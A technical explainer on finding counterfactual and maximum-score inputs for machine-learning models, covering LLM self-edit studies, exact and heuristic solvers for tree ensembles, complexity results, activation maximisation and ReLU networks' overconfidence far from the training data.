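Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how good these proposals are. They built three datasets of roughly 1,600 to 1,920 rows each, containing every combination of their features. In one, the model predicts from age and education whether a person earns over $50,000; the others concern house prices and heart disease. They asked seven language models to classify every row, so that for each starting case they could find the nearest row that the model classified differently. Then they asked each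 model to edit the starting case so that its classification would change, once with no other instruction and once with the instruction to make the edit as small as possible.

Without further conditions, the edits nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. On the income data, an average of 97 per cent changed the answer. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets, but its edits overshot the nearest solution by 16, 42 and 50 per cent of the greatest distance possible in the data. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time.

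When the researchers told the models to keep the edit small, average success on the income data fell to 36 per cent. The successful edits were close to the nearest solution, but across all models and datasets only 15 per cent matched it exactly. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers don't explain the failures. o3 correctly picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials, so arithmetic doesn't explain its failures either. In 30 reasoning transcripts that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input. Telling it to do so raised its success on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

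These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, although the stronger models in the group were not consistently better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did find a clear effect of size in ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own verdict with 3 per cent of its edits, and the largest with 82 per cent. For Qwen the figures were 17 and 94 per cent. Across both of the study's tasks, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

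They too had asked for minimal edits, but a verdict on a review is probably easier to flip than one on a row of numbers. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes the text well past the boundary, and nobody can list every possible review to find the nearest one that flips the verdict. Their results therefore show that large models can flip their own verdicts, but not that they can locate the boundary. A prompt that made the edits look better didn't always raise the success rate. When the largest Qwen model first had to list the words behind its verdict, its edits to film reviews overlapped more with the evidence that human annotators had marked, but its success rate fell from 94 to 83 per cent.

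An edit that changes the input more than necessary is still a useful start for someone who only wants a solution. They can undo its changes one at a time, as the growing spheres method does, and query the model after each one to check the result.

### Smoothing the trees

Someone with access to the trees in a random forest can do more than query it. In *Actionable Interpretability through Optimizable Counterfactual Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues replace every yes-or-no split in the trees with a sigmoid, which gives the forest a gradient.

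Take a tree with one split: a score of 0.9 if income is above 0.4, and 0.2 otherwise. At an income of 0.3 the score is 0.2 and the slope is zero. The smoothed tree sends the applicant partly down both branches. The share that goes to the higher leaf is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ · (income − 0.4)))

where σ sets the steepness. With σ = 10 the share is 0.27, the smoothed score is 0.39 and the slope is about 1.4, so gradient descent has a direction to follow. With σ = 100 the smoothed score is almost exactly the true 0.2, but the slope drops to 0.003. The closer the copy is to the real tree, the less help its gradient gives. In deeper trees, the program multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the leaves.

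The method takes gradients from the smoothed forest but checks the class on the original forest, so errors in the smoothed copy can't produce a false solution. It needs every split and leaf value, which means nearly full access to the model. A lender or an auditor with the model file can use it, but an applicant with only a web form can't.

Lucic and colleagues compared the smoothed search with feature tweaking, an older method that also uses the trees' internal structure. Feature tweaking takes one tree at a time and changes the input just enough to reach a leaf of the desired class. This often changes that tree's vote without changing the forest's decision. For a random forest that rates white wines, the smoothed search found solutions at an average L2 distance of 0.124 from the original input, against 0.151 for feature tweaking. Under L1 it did slightly worse, at 0.199 against 0.185.

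### How the methods compare

Shared benchmarks for these methods go back to CARLA, a software library from 2021, and a survey with its own tests that Riccardo Guidotti published in 2022. Brughmans and colleagues ran a large comparison of their own, with ten methods on 40 datasets. These are some of their results for random forests, where a rank of 1 is best and 10 is worst:

| Method | Cases with no answer | Average time per solution | Rank for few changes | Rank for short distance |
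|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE (version for few changes) | 0% | 0.6 seconds | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| What-If Tool (nearest real case) | 0% | 0.1 seconds | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| SEDC (replaces values with averages) | 28% | 1.5 seconds | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| CFproto, without gradients | 32% | 13 minutes | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| DiCE, without gradients | 37% | 34 minutes | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| GeCo (evolutionary search) | over 60% | 6.5 seconds | 7.7 | 7.9 |

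SEDC is the tabular version of Martens and Provost's word-removal search. CFproto and DiCE normally use gradients, and both are slow here because they were run without them. A method that found no counterfactual for a case got the worst rank for that case, so the ranks favour methods that always find one. NICE therefore leads in few changes and short distances partly because it finds counterfactuals more often.

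Ranks can't tell a user how much unnecessary change a method asks for. For that one needs the true shortest distance, which an exact solver can supply. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, used it as the yardstick for three heuristic methods on five datasets, with forests of 100 trees and 1,000 starting cases per forest. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest dataset average:

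| Method | Time for 1,000 cases | Cases with no answer | Distance, as a multiple of the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRE | 0.5 to 24 seconds | 0% | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| Feature tweaking | 1 to 12 minutes | 41 to 93% | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| DiCE, by random sampling | 14 to 33 minutes | 1 to 17% | 1.0 to 4.8 |

LIRE searches only the regions of the forest that contain training cases, so, like NICE, it always finds an answer. The times exclude LIRE's one-off preparation, which takes 2 to 33 seconds. Feature tweaking looks better on distance than it should, because its average covers only the cases it solved, which were probably easier. DiCE took about one to two seconds per case here and 34 minutes in the earlier comparison, so run times depend heavily on the software version and settings.

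The distances matter most to an applicant. DiCE's solutions were on average 4.8 times as far away as necessary on the seeds dataset and 4.4 times on the diabetes dataset. On data about criminal reoffending, all three methods came within about 10 per cent of the shortest distance whenever they found an answer. A user who runs only a heuristic can't tell whether its answer is close to the shortest distance or several times as far away.

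## Can a solver prove that no nearer or higher-scoring input exists?

For tree ensembles such as random forests and boosted trees, an exact search can prove that no solution is nearer than the one it returns, or that no input reaches a given threshold.

### Why trees allow exact search

A forest's score changes only where a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees. These thresholds divide the input space into finitely many boxes, each with a constant score, so a solver can find the nearest solution by comparing boxes.

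Take a forest that averages the scores of three trees, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

- Tree A gives 0.2 if income is at most 40, and 0.8 otherwise.
- Tree B gives 0.9 if debt is at most 10, and 0.3 otherwise.
- Tree C gives 0.4 if income is at most 60. For higher incomes it gives 0.9 if debt is at most 20, and 0.5 otherwise.

Each feature has two thresholds, which makes nine boxes:

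| | Debt up to 10 | Debt over 10, up to 20 | Debt over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Income over 40, up to 60 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income over 60 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.533 |

An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 15 has a score of 0.3, and the lender's threshold is 0.6. Three boxes meet the threshold. The nearest solution is an income just over 40 with a debt of 10, which scores 0.7 and is at an L1 distance of about 5 + 5 = 10 from the applicant. Changing debt alone never raises the score above 0.5, and changing income alone works only above 60, a distance of about 25. A greedy search that always makes the single change with the largest gain in score would raise the income above 60 and stop there, about two and a half times as far from the applicant as the nearest solution.

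The table also shows that the highest possible score is 0.867, so no applicant can reach 0.9, whatever their income and debt.

A realistic forest has too many boxes to list. One hundred trees with five levels of splits have up to 3,100 splits. If these are spread evenly over ten features, each feature has 310 thresholds and there are about 10²⁵ boxes. An exact solver therefore has to rule out large groups of boxes at once.

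### Writing the forest as constraints

The solver needs the problem as a list of variables and constraints. Each leaf gets a variable that equals 1 if the input ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. For the three trees, call them a₁ and a₂, b₁ and b₂, and c₁ to c₃, in the order of the rules above. An input reaches exactly one leaf per tree:

a₁ + a₂ = 1, b₁ + b₂ = 1, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1

Each leaf also constrains the features. If a₁ = 1, income is at most 40, and if c₂ = 1, income is above 60 and debt is at most 20. Without these constraints, the solver could choose a₁ and c₂ together, although no income satisfies both. Of the 12 ways to pick one leaf per tree, 5 require contradictory feature values.

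The average score must be at least 0.6, so the three leaf scores must add up to at least 1.8:

0.2a₁ + 0.8a₂ + 0.9b₁ + 0.3b₂ + 0.4c₁ + 0.9c₂ + 0.5c₃ ≥ 1.8

The solver minimises the distance |income − 35| + |debt − 15|. To find the highest score, it ignores distance and maximises the left side of the score constraint. The outputs of boosted trees usually add up to a logit, so a probability threshold of 0.8 becomes a sum of at least 1.39. Fixing a feature or limiting its range takes one more constraint.

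Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used such an encoding to measure how little an attacker, such as a spammer, has to change to get past a classifier. Theirs is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. The distance contains absolute values, which aren't linear, but only the thresholds matter. Let p₄₀ equal 1 if income is at most 40, and p₆₀ equal 1 if income is at most 60. The cost of changing income is then

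25 − 5p₄₀ − 20p₆₀

which is 0 up to 40, 5 between 40 and 60, and 25 above 60. The constraint p₄₀ ≤ p₆₀ keeps the two consistent. Since there is no smallest income above 40, Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001, and this is what "just over 40" means in practice.

The solver proves that no better solution exists by splitting the problem into parts and discarding those that can't contain one. For each part, it lets the 0-or-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. The minimum of this easier problem is a lower bound on the part's true minimum. If the bound is no lower than the value of the best solution found so far, the solver discards the part.

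The three-tree example is small enough to solve by hand. If income is at most 40, the score never exceeds 0.5, so there is no solution. If income is above 60, the cost is at least 25. In between, the score exceeds 0.5 only if debt is at most 10, and the lowest cost of achieving that is 10. These three cases cover every input, so the minimum cost is 10.

### Satisfiability, integer and constraint solvers

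Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, present MACE, a method that translates the model and the distance into logical formulas. A solver then either finds an input within a given distance that has the desired class or proves that none exists. MACE uses the result to halve the range in which the shortest distance must lie, then checks again.

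For the loan applicant, the search might start with distances between 0 and 40. A solution exists within 20 but not within 10, because the income must be slightly above 40, which puts the total distance slightly above 10. A solution also exists within 15, so after three checks the shortest distance is known to lie between 10 and 15. If the starting range is 0 to 1, ten checks narrow it to 0.001 and seventeen to 0.00001. If the search stops early, the largest distance at which the solver has ruled out a solution is still a proven lower bound.

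*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents OCEAN, which returns to integer programming, a method Zhicheng Cui and colleagues had applied to tree ensembles in 2015. Its main improvement is using far fewer 0-or-1 variables. An input passes through at most one split on each level of a tree, so one variable per level can record whether it goes left or right. A tree with five levels of splits then needs five such variables instead of one for each of up to 31 splits.

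Parmentier and Vidal compared the methods on eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees and 20 starting cases per dataset. OCEAN took 0.5 to 3 seconds per solution on average. The older integer program exceeded the 15-minute limit on two datasets, and MACE exceeded it on four. On the credit card data, MACE's solutions were 1.2 times as far away as the nearest ones. Its tolerance was 0.001, which is probably too large when the distances are tiny.

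In the same test, feature tweaking, a heuristic that changes the input to suit one tree at a time, found no solution on two datasets. On the other six, its solutions were on average 1.4 to 31.7 times as far from the original input as the nearest solution, and more than ten times as far on three of them. In the previous section's comparison of heuristics, its worst dataset average was only 3.2. The two studies used different implementations and mostly different data, so the size of the error depends heavily on the set-up.

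In 2025, Alesya Raevskaya and Tuomo Lehtonen published a version for MaxSAT solvers, which work with two kinds of logical statement. Hard statements must hold, and soft ones may be broken at a price. The rules of the forest are hard. The soft statements keep the applicant on their present side of each threshold:

| Soft statement | Price of breaking it |
|---|---|
| Income stays at or below 40 | 5 |
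| Income stays at or below 60 | 20 |
| Debt stays above 10 | 5 |
| Debt stays at or below 20 | 5 |

The nearest solution breaks the first and third statements, for a total of 10. Raising income alone to just over 60 breaks the first and second, for a total of 25.

Raevskaya and Lehtonen's version covers forests with hard voting, where each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. Counting votes takes far fewer logical statements than adding up scores such as 0.2 and 0.9. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) extended the method to forests that average scores and compared it with their own new method, CPCF.

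CPCF uses constraint programming, in which each variable has a finite list of possible values and the solver repeatedly removes values that can't be part of a solution. Each numerical feature has one variable, the number of the interval it falls in. In the example, income has three possible values, at distances of 0, 5 and 25 from the original input. If income is in the lowest interval, tree A gives 0.2 and tree C gives 0.4. Even with 0.9 from tree B, the sum is 1.5, below the required 1.8, so the solver can permanently remove that interval. Switching from L1 to squared L2 distance only changes CPCF's listed distances to 0, 25 and 625, but it makes OCEAN's problem quadratic and harder to solve.

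### Which solver is fastest?

Khouna, Emine and colleagues ran the four methods on ten datasets, with 250 searches per dataset for each type of ensemble and a limit of 15 minutes per search. The standard ensemble had 100 trees with up to five levels of splits. MaxSAT was fastest for random forests with hard voting, and CPCF was fastest for forests that average scores and for boosted trees. OCEAN was about as fast as CPCF, excluding the time needed to set up the problem. Setup time matters less when a lender runs many searches on one model. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

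These are median times per solution, including set-up, for random forests that average scores:

| Dataset | Features | CPCF | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal reoffending) | 5 | 2.0 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| German credit | 9 | 3.4 seconds | 13.9 seconds |
| Adult (income) | 11 | 4.6 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Credit card default | 14 | 3.1 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Online news | 47 | 6.3 seconds | 41.9 seconds |
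| Spam | 57 | 11.6 seconds | 61.9 seconds |

OCEAN's times are longer than those Parmentier and Vidal reported, partly because their figures excluded set-up time. CPCF and OCEAN both finished with a proof in more than 99 per cent of searches on the standard ensembles. So for a model of this size, there is little reason to use a heuristic unless the answer is needed within a second or two.

Even an unfinished run can be useful, because CPCF and OCEAN report the best solution so far together with a lower bound on the distance to any solution. If the best solution is at distance 12 and the bound is 9, the applicant knows that the suggested change is at most a third larger than necessary. Khouna and colleagues found that CPCF reaches good solutions earlier than OCEAN, which makes it the better choice under a tight time limit.

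### Preparing all the answers in advance

With the method Khouna and colleagues describe in *Counterfactual Maps*, a lender can compute the boxes once and then look up the nearest one for each of thousands of rejected applicants.

The preparation first converts the forest into a single equivalent partition and merges boxes with the same decision where possible. In the three-tree example with a threshold of 0.6, the three boxes that lead to approval become two. One covers incomes over 40 with debts up to 10, and the other incomes over 60 with debts between 10 and 20. The distance to a box is easy to compute because each feature contributes only the amount by which it lies outside the box. Our applicant is 10 from the first box and 25 from the second.

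With millions of boxes, even this comparison takes too long, so the program arranges them in a search tree. It groups neighbouring boxes and stores the smallest box that encloses each group. No box in a group can be nearer than the enclosing box. The search opens the nearest group first and stops when every unopened group is at least as far away as the best box found, which proves that no box is nearer.

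On forests of 100 trees, the times were as follows:

| Dataset | One-off preparation | Counterfactual map, per solution | OCEAN, per solution | Nodes in the search tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds | 280 |
| FICO (credit) | 0.9 seconds | 18 milliseconds | 1.3 seconds | 4,790 |
| Seeds | 2 minutes | 8.5 milliseconds | 5.1 seconds | 1.6 million |
| Diabetes | 8 minutes | 32 milliseconds | 43 seconds | 4.5 million |
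| Breast cancer | 9 minutes | 45 milliseconds | 1.1 seconds | 2.5 million |

A search on the breast cancer data visited about 2,700 of the 2.5 million nodes on average. With preparation time included, the method becomes faster overall than OCEAN after about 11 solutions on the diabetes data and about 500 on the breast cancer data.

The preparation also limits the method. The diabetes data have only eight features, but all are numerical and produce many different thresholds, so the search tree takes up 3.2 gigabytes. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble. The boxes also record only decisions and not scores, so a lender who moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 has to build a new map.

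*An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025) presents a method that converts a forest into one equivalent tree more than ten times as fast as earlier conversion programs. The speedup might make conversion practical for larger models, but it wouldn't reduce the number of boxes that a forest needs.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, note that the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of leaves. LIRE, their heuristic from the previous section, avoids this by searching only boxes that contain real cases, so it misses the nearest solution if that lies in an empty box.

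### Neural networks

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. MACE encodes each unit as the statement that either its input z is at least 0 and its output is z, or z is negative and its output is 0.

Consider a network with a single ReLU unit, where z = income − debt and the logit is twice the unit's output minus 1. The features are again in standard deviations. If the unit is off, the logit is −1 and the score stays at 0.27. If it is on, the score reaches 0.5 when income exceeds debt by 0.5. The applicant from the first section has an income of −0.5 and a debt of 1, so z is −1.5 and must rise by 2. Changing either feature by one unit changes z by one unit, so these two cases prove that the shortest L1 distance to a score of 0.5 is 2.

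Twenty ReLU units have up to 2²⁰ combinations of on and off, about a million. In a tree, each split tests one feature, so the solver can calculate in advance how far a feature must change to reach each interval. A ReLU unit can depend on all the features, and units in later layers also depend on the earlier units. The regions in which the network behaves linearly therefore have slanted sides, and the solver has to calculate the distance to each region it can't rule out.

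Karimi and colleagues tested a network with two layers of ten units. MACE's average time per solution ranged from one minute on the COMPAS data to 12 hours on the census income data, where it measured L1 distance with the tightest tolerance. On random forests, the averages ranged from 3 seconds to under 2 minutes. These 2020 results used a general-purpose solver, and Karimi and colleagues noted that others had already developed more efficient methods for large networks. The results show how quickly the difficulty grows, but not how large a network today's best tools can handle.

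### How hard is the problem in general?

A problem counts as tractable in theory if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which most researchers think is false. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and has solutions that are quick to check.

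*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* collects the results for different models:

| Model | Finding the nearest solution |
|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature never lowers the predicted class) | Polynomial |
| Nearest neighbours, continuous features | Polynomial under L2, NP-complete under L1 |
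| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear models | NP-complete |

The proof is easy for a single tree because each leaf covers one box of inputs, and a program can check every box. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one leaf per tree, and no known method always avoids searching a large share of them.

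Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input that a tree ensemble scores above 0 is NP-hard, by converting a standard NP-complete problem into a tree ensemble. The problem is to make every statement in a list true at once, where each statement looks like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". For 13 statements, they build 13 trees, each of which outputs 1 if its statement is true and −13 if it is false. The total is 13 if every statement is true and −1 or less if any is false, so finding an input with a total above 0 solves the original problem.

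The proof doesn't use distance, so finding any input above the threshold is NP-complete even without a starting case. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier, because an algorithm that always returned a solution within a thousand times the shortest distance would still have to find a solution whenever one exists, and so would solve the puzzle.

The hardness survey proves a related result for the penalty objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the squared gap between the model's output and the target to a multiple of the distance. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a fixed factor of the best, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model, unless P = NP. These theorems, like most in the survey, assume binary features, and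 much less is known about continuous ones.

These results all concern the worst case. A forest trained on loan data rarely resembles a logic puzzle, so solvers can finish in seconds. But a model can also become hard to search in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell handwritten twos from sixes, then made a hardened version by adding more than 11 million adversarial examples during training. The solver found the nearest adversarial examples for the ordinary version, but was still searching after a day on the hardened one.

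### What a proof covers

A solver can prove that a solution is the nearest only under the distance that the user chose. For the three-tree applicant, the nearest solution under L1 changes both income and debt. Under L0, which counts changed features, raising income alone to just over 60 is better. Raising income alone is also better under a weighted L1 that treats reducing debt by a pound as five times as hard as earning a pound more, because the two-feature solution then has a distance of 5 + 25 = 30.

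Constraints affect the result just as much. Karimi and colleagues found that on the census income data, 20 per cent of the nearest solutions for a random forest under L1 changed the person's age. When they ruled this out, the shortest distance for these people roughly doubled on average. Adding constraints can also leave no solution. If the three-tree applicant can't earn more than 40, a solver will prove that no solution exists, although the lender approves plenty of other applicants. A person who reads only "no solution" might conclude that the model can never approve them, when the result depends on the income limit set for the search.

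The user also has to check that the solver finished. The program ocean-py carries out these searches, and its *Source code for ocean.maxsat._explainer* lists "OPTIMAL" and "INFEASIBLE" as possible results. Either result comes with a proof, but a search that reaches its time limit has not shown that no solution exists.

A proven optimum may not be the only one. For one tissue sample in the breast cancer data, OCEAN and the counterfactual map found different solutions, both at the minimum distance of 8. OCEAN raised the score for the cell nucleoli, while the map left that score unchanged and raised the score for cell shape more than OCEAN did. A doctor who saw only one of these solutions might think the nucleoli were essential to the classification, or that they played no part.

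The proof also applies only to the exact model given to the solver. ocean-py's *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* lets the user choose between averaging scores and counting votes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If the three trees average their scores, raising the applicant's income to just over 40 is enough, at a cost of 5. If each tree votes, only tree A votes for approval after that change, so the applicant also has to reduce the debt, at a total cost of 10. A user who picks the wrong setting gets a valid proof about a model that the lender doesn't use.

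Retraining has a similar effect. If a new version of tree A moves its threshold from 40 to 41, an applicant who followed the original advice and now earns just over 40 scores 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the lender refuses the loan again. A solution can also be proved nearest and still be unrealistic. On the seeds data, only 18 per cent of the nearest solutions that CPCF found passed an isolation forest, a test for unusual inputs.

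## What comes out when the search maximises confidence, and can the score be believed?

Most of the searches described so far stay close to a starting case. Someone designing a new product, or trying to see what a model has learned about a class, looks instead for the input with the highest score anywhere.

In the loan model, where the logit is 2·income − debt + 2·years − 1, this search never ends, because every step of length 1 in the direction of the weights adds 3 to the logit. If the user caps each feature at 3 standard deviations from the mean, the search stops at the corner (3, −3, 3), which is the highest income, lowest debt and most years in the job that the caps allow. The logit there is 14 and the score is 0.999999. If the three features were independent and normally distributed, about one applicant in 400 million would be this extreme on all three. The lender has almost certainly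 never lent to anyone like that, so it has no data on whether such people repay.

A penalty can replace the caps. Suppose the search maximises

logit(x) − λ · ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the squared L2 distance from the average applicant. For a linear model the answer is the weights divided by 2λ. With λ = 1 that is (1, −0.5, 1), with a score of 0.97. With λ = 0.5 it is (2, −1, 2), with a score of 0.9997. Each input is the best one under its own penalty, so a maximum-score input means little unless the user also reports what kept the search within bounds.

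Tree ensembles have a highest score, because the score is constant beyond the last threshold. In the three-tree example, the highest score is 0.867. Someone with a debt of £5,000 gets this score with an income of either £61,000 or £61 million, even though the data may contain nobody with an income of £61 million.

### Images that maximise a class score

Much of the evidence about maximum-score inputs comes from image networks, where anyone can look at the result. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named the method activation maximisation. They wanted to know what a single unit inside a network responds to, so they searched for the input that maximises the unit's output, or activation:

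x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the activation and ρ is a fixed length. The search starts from random pixels, takes a step along the gradient, rescales the image to the average length of the training images, and repeats until the activation stops rising. On handwritten digits, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised Erhan and colleagues, because such a complicated function could easily have had many separate peaks.

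Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to the classes of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed length with the squared L2 penalty used above and started from a blank image. The resulting images contained parts of the right objects, often repeated several times in one picture.

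Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class's logit rather than its softmax score, because the search can raise the score by lowering the other classes' logits, without adding anything that belongs to the class. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, giving the first a score of 0.67. If the search lowers the other two logits to −2 and −3, the first class's score rises to 0.98 although its own logit hasn't changed. When they maximised the score instead, the images were less clear.

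*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested how confident a network could be about a picture that shows nothing recognisable, which neither study above did. It used an evolutionary search that altered pictures at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static for all ten digits, each scoring at least 0.9999 for its digit.

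AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median score over the 1,000 classes was only 0.22, though 45 classes reached 0.99. A second version of the search evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns and reached a median score of 0.88 after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with scores of 0.9999.

The images contained recognisable features of the classes they scored highly for. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated such a detail over and over, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the score a little. To score highly, an image needs only the features that separate its class from the other 999, so the search doesn't need to add the rest of the object.

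Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that these networks estimate only P(class | input), the probability of each class given the input, and not P(input), how likely such an input is to occur. A softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes the network was trained on, even for an image that belongs to none of them. The region that a classifier assigns to "baseball" can therefore be far larger than the region that contains photographs of baseballs, and an input deep inside the larger region can score close to 1 without resembling any of those photographs.

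Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class helped on ImageNet, where the median score of newly evolved images fell from 0.88 to 0.12. It did not help on the digits, where each new network over 15 rounds of retraining still gave scores of 0.9999 to a new batch of unrecognisable images.

### How the images became recognisable

These networks are more than a decade old, but the basic result still holds. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which searches for images that match a concept inside a network, reports that optimisation without further restrictions often produces fine-grained noise. Researchers have produced clearer images by restricting the search or changing the classifier.

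Researchers first tried restricting the search. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties to get more recognisable images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* searched only among pictures that a separate image-generating network could draw, which looked almost real. But if the generator can draw only plausible pictures, finding a plausible picture is no evidence that the classifier would give static a low score.

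Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, changed the classifier instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a small distance of each image:

minimise the average of max loss(x + δ, y) over all small changes δ

After such training, changes too small to notice have less effect on the score. A search has to make larger changes to raise it, and these tend to be visible, such as adding stripes to a horse to turn it into a zebra. Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry random images, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class, and raised the class score by gradient ascent. The results look like dogs, birds and other objects, although no part of the system was trained to generate images.

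Santurkar and colleagues generated images by searching for high confidence in one classifier, and the images did well on one standard measure of image quality but badly on another. Their Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels with confidence, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that images found this way also produce inflated confidence in another classifier. If so, a second classifier is a poor check on the first one's maximum-score inputs.

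Adversarial training can't supply features that the classifier never learned. One horse-and-zebra classifier relied on the background, so maximising its score changed the background instead of the animal. This is useful to a developer because it exposes the shortcut.

Recent versions of the search use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, keep the diffusion model fixed and adjust its starting noise and its encoded text prompt until the picture has the desired effect on a classifier. In one test they maximised the difference between two classifiers' scores for the same class. One was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and the other was CLIP, which compares an image with the text of each class name.

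The search generated pictures of waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", and of spoons on a wooden table that it classified as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then looked up real photographs of the same things, and CLIP made the same errors. This second step matters most here because it shows that the fault also affects real photographs. A high score for a generated picture shows only how the classifier scores that picture.

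*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of noise. It adjusts a text prompt until the images a diffusion model generates from it score highly for a class, so the developer also gets a readable prompt. In a study with 100 participants, people compared generated images with the regions the classifier relied on. They more often saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER's images than with those from an earlier diffusion method, but the earlier method did better on shape, texture and colour. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to diffusion models themselves, to show what their internal features represent.

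### Why a ReLU network's score approaches 1 far from the data

The loan model's score approaches 1 because the model is linear. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that nearly all ReLU networks have the same property. Multiplying every feature of almost any input by the same number α makes the score of some class approach 1 as α grows.

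The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and in each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line through x, 2x, 3x and so on must eventually enter a last region and stay there.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ no longer change. Unless two classes tie, one class has the largest slope s, and its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α.
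3. The score of the leading class is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As every lead grows without limit, the sum shrinks to 0 and the score approaches 1.

Even a small difference in slope is enough to produce a high score. Suppose there are two classes, and in the last region the first class's logit gains on the second's by only 0.1 for each unit of α, after starting 2 behind. Its lead is then 0.1α − 2. A score of 0.999 needs a lead of about 6.9, which the network reaches at α = 89.

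The theorem doesn't establish which class will score highest. Multiplying the rejected applicant's input of (−0.5, 1, 0) by 5 gives (−2.5, 5, 0), which has a logit of −11, so the model gives "default" a score of 0.99998. The words "almost any" exclude ties, such as an applicant at (0.5, 1, 0), whose logit is −1 at every scale because the income and debt cancel out. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical slopes for every feature within a region. The network with a single ReLU unit in the previous section breaks this condition. When debt exceeds income, its unit is off and the score stays at 0.27 however far out the input goes. Hein and colleagues consider such regions very unlikely in a normally trained network with many units.

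The proof covers only networks made of linear pieces, and many newer networks use smooth units such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a measured GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows without limit on one side and flattens out on the other. One measurement doesn't prove that all GELU networks behave this way, but it gives no reason to expect smooth units to solve the problem.

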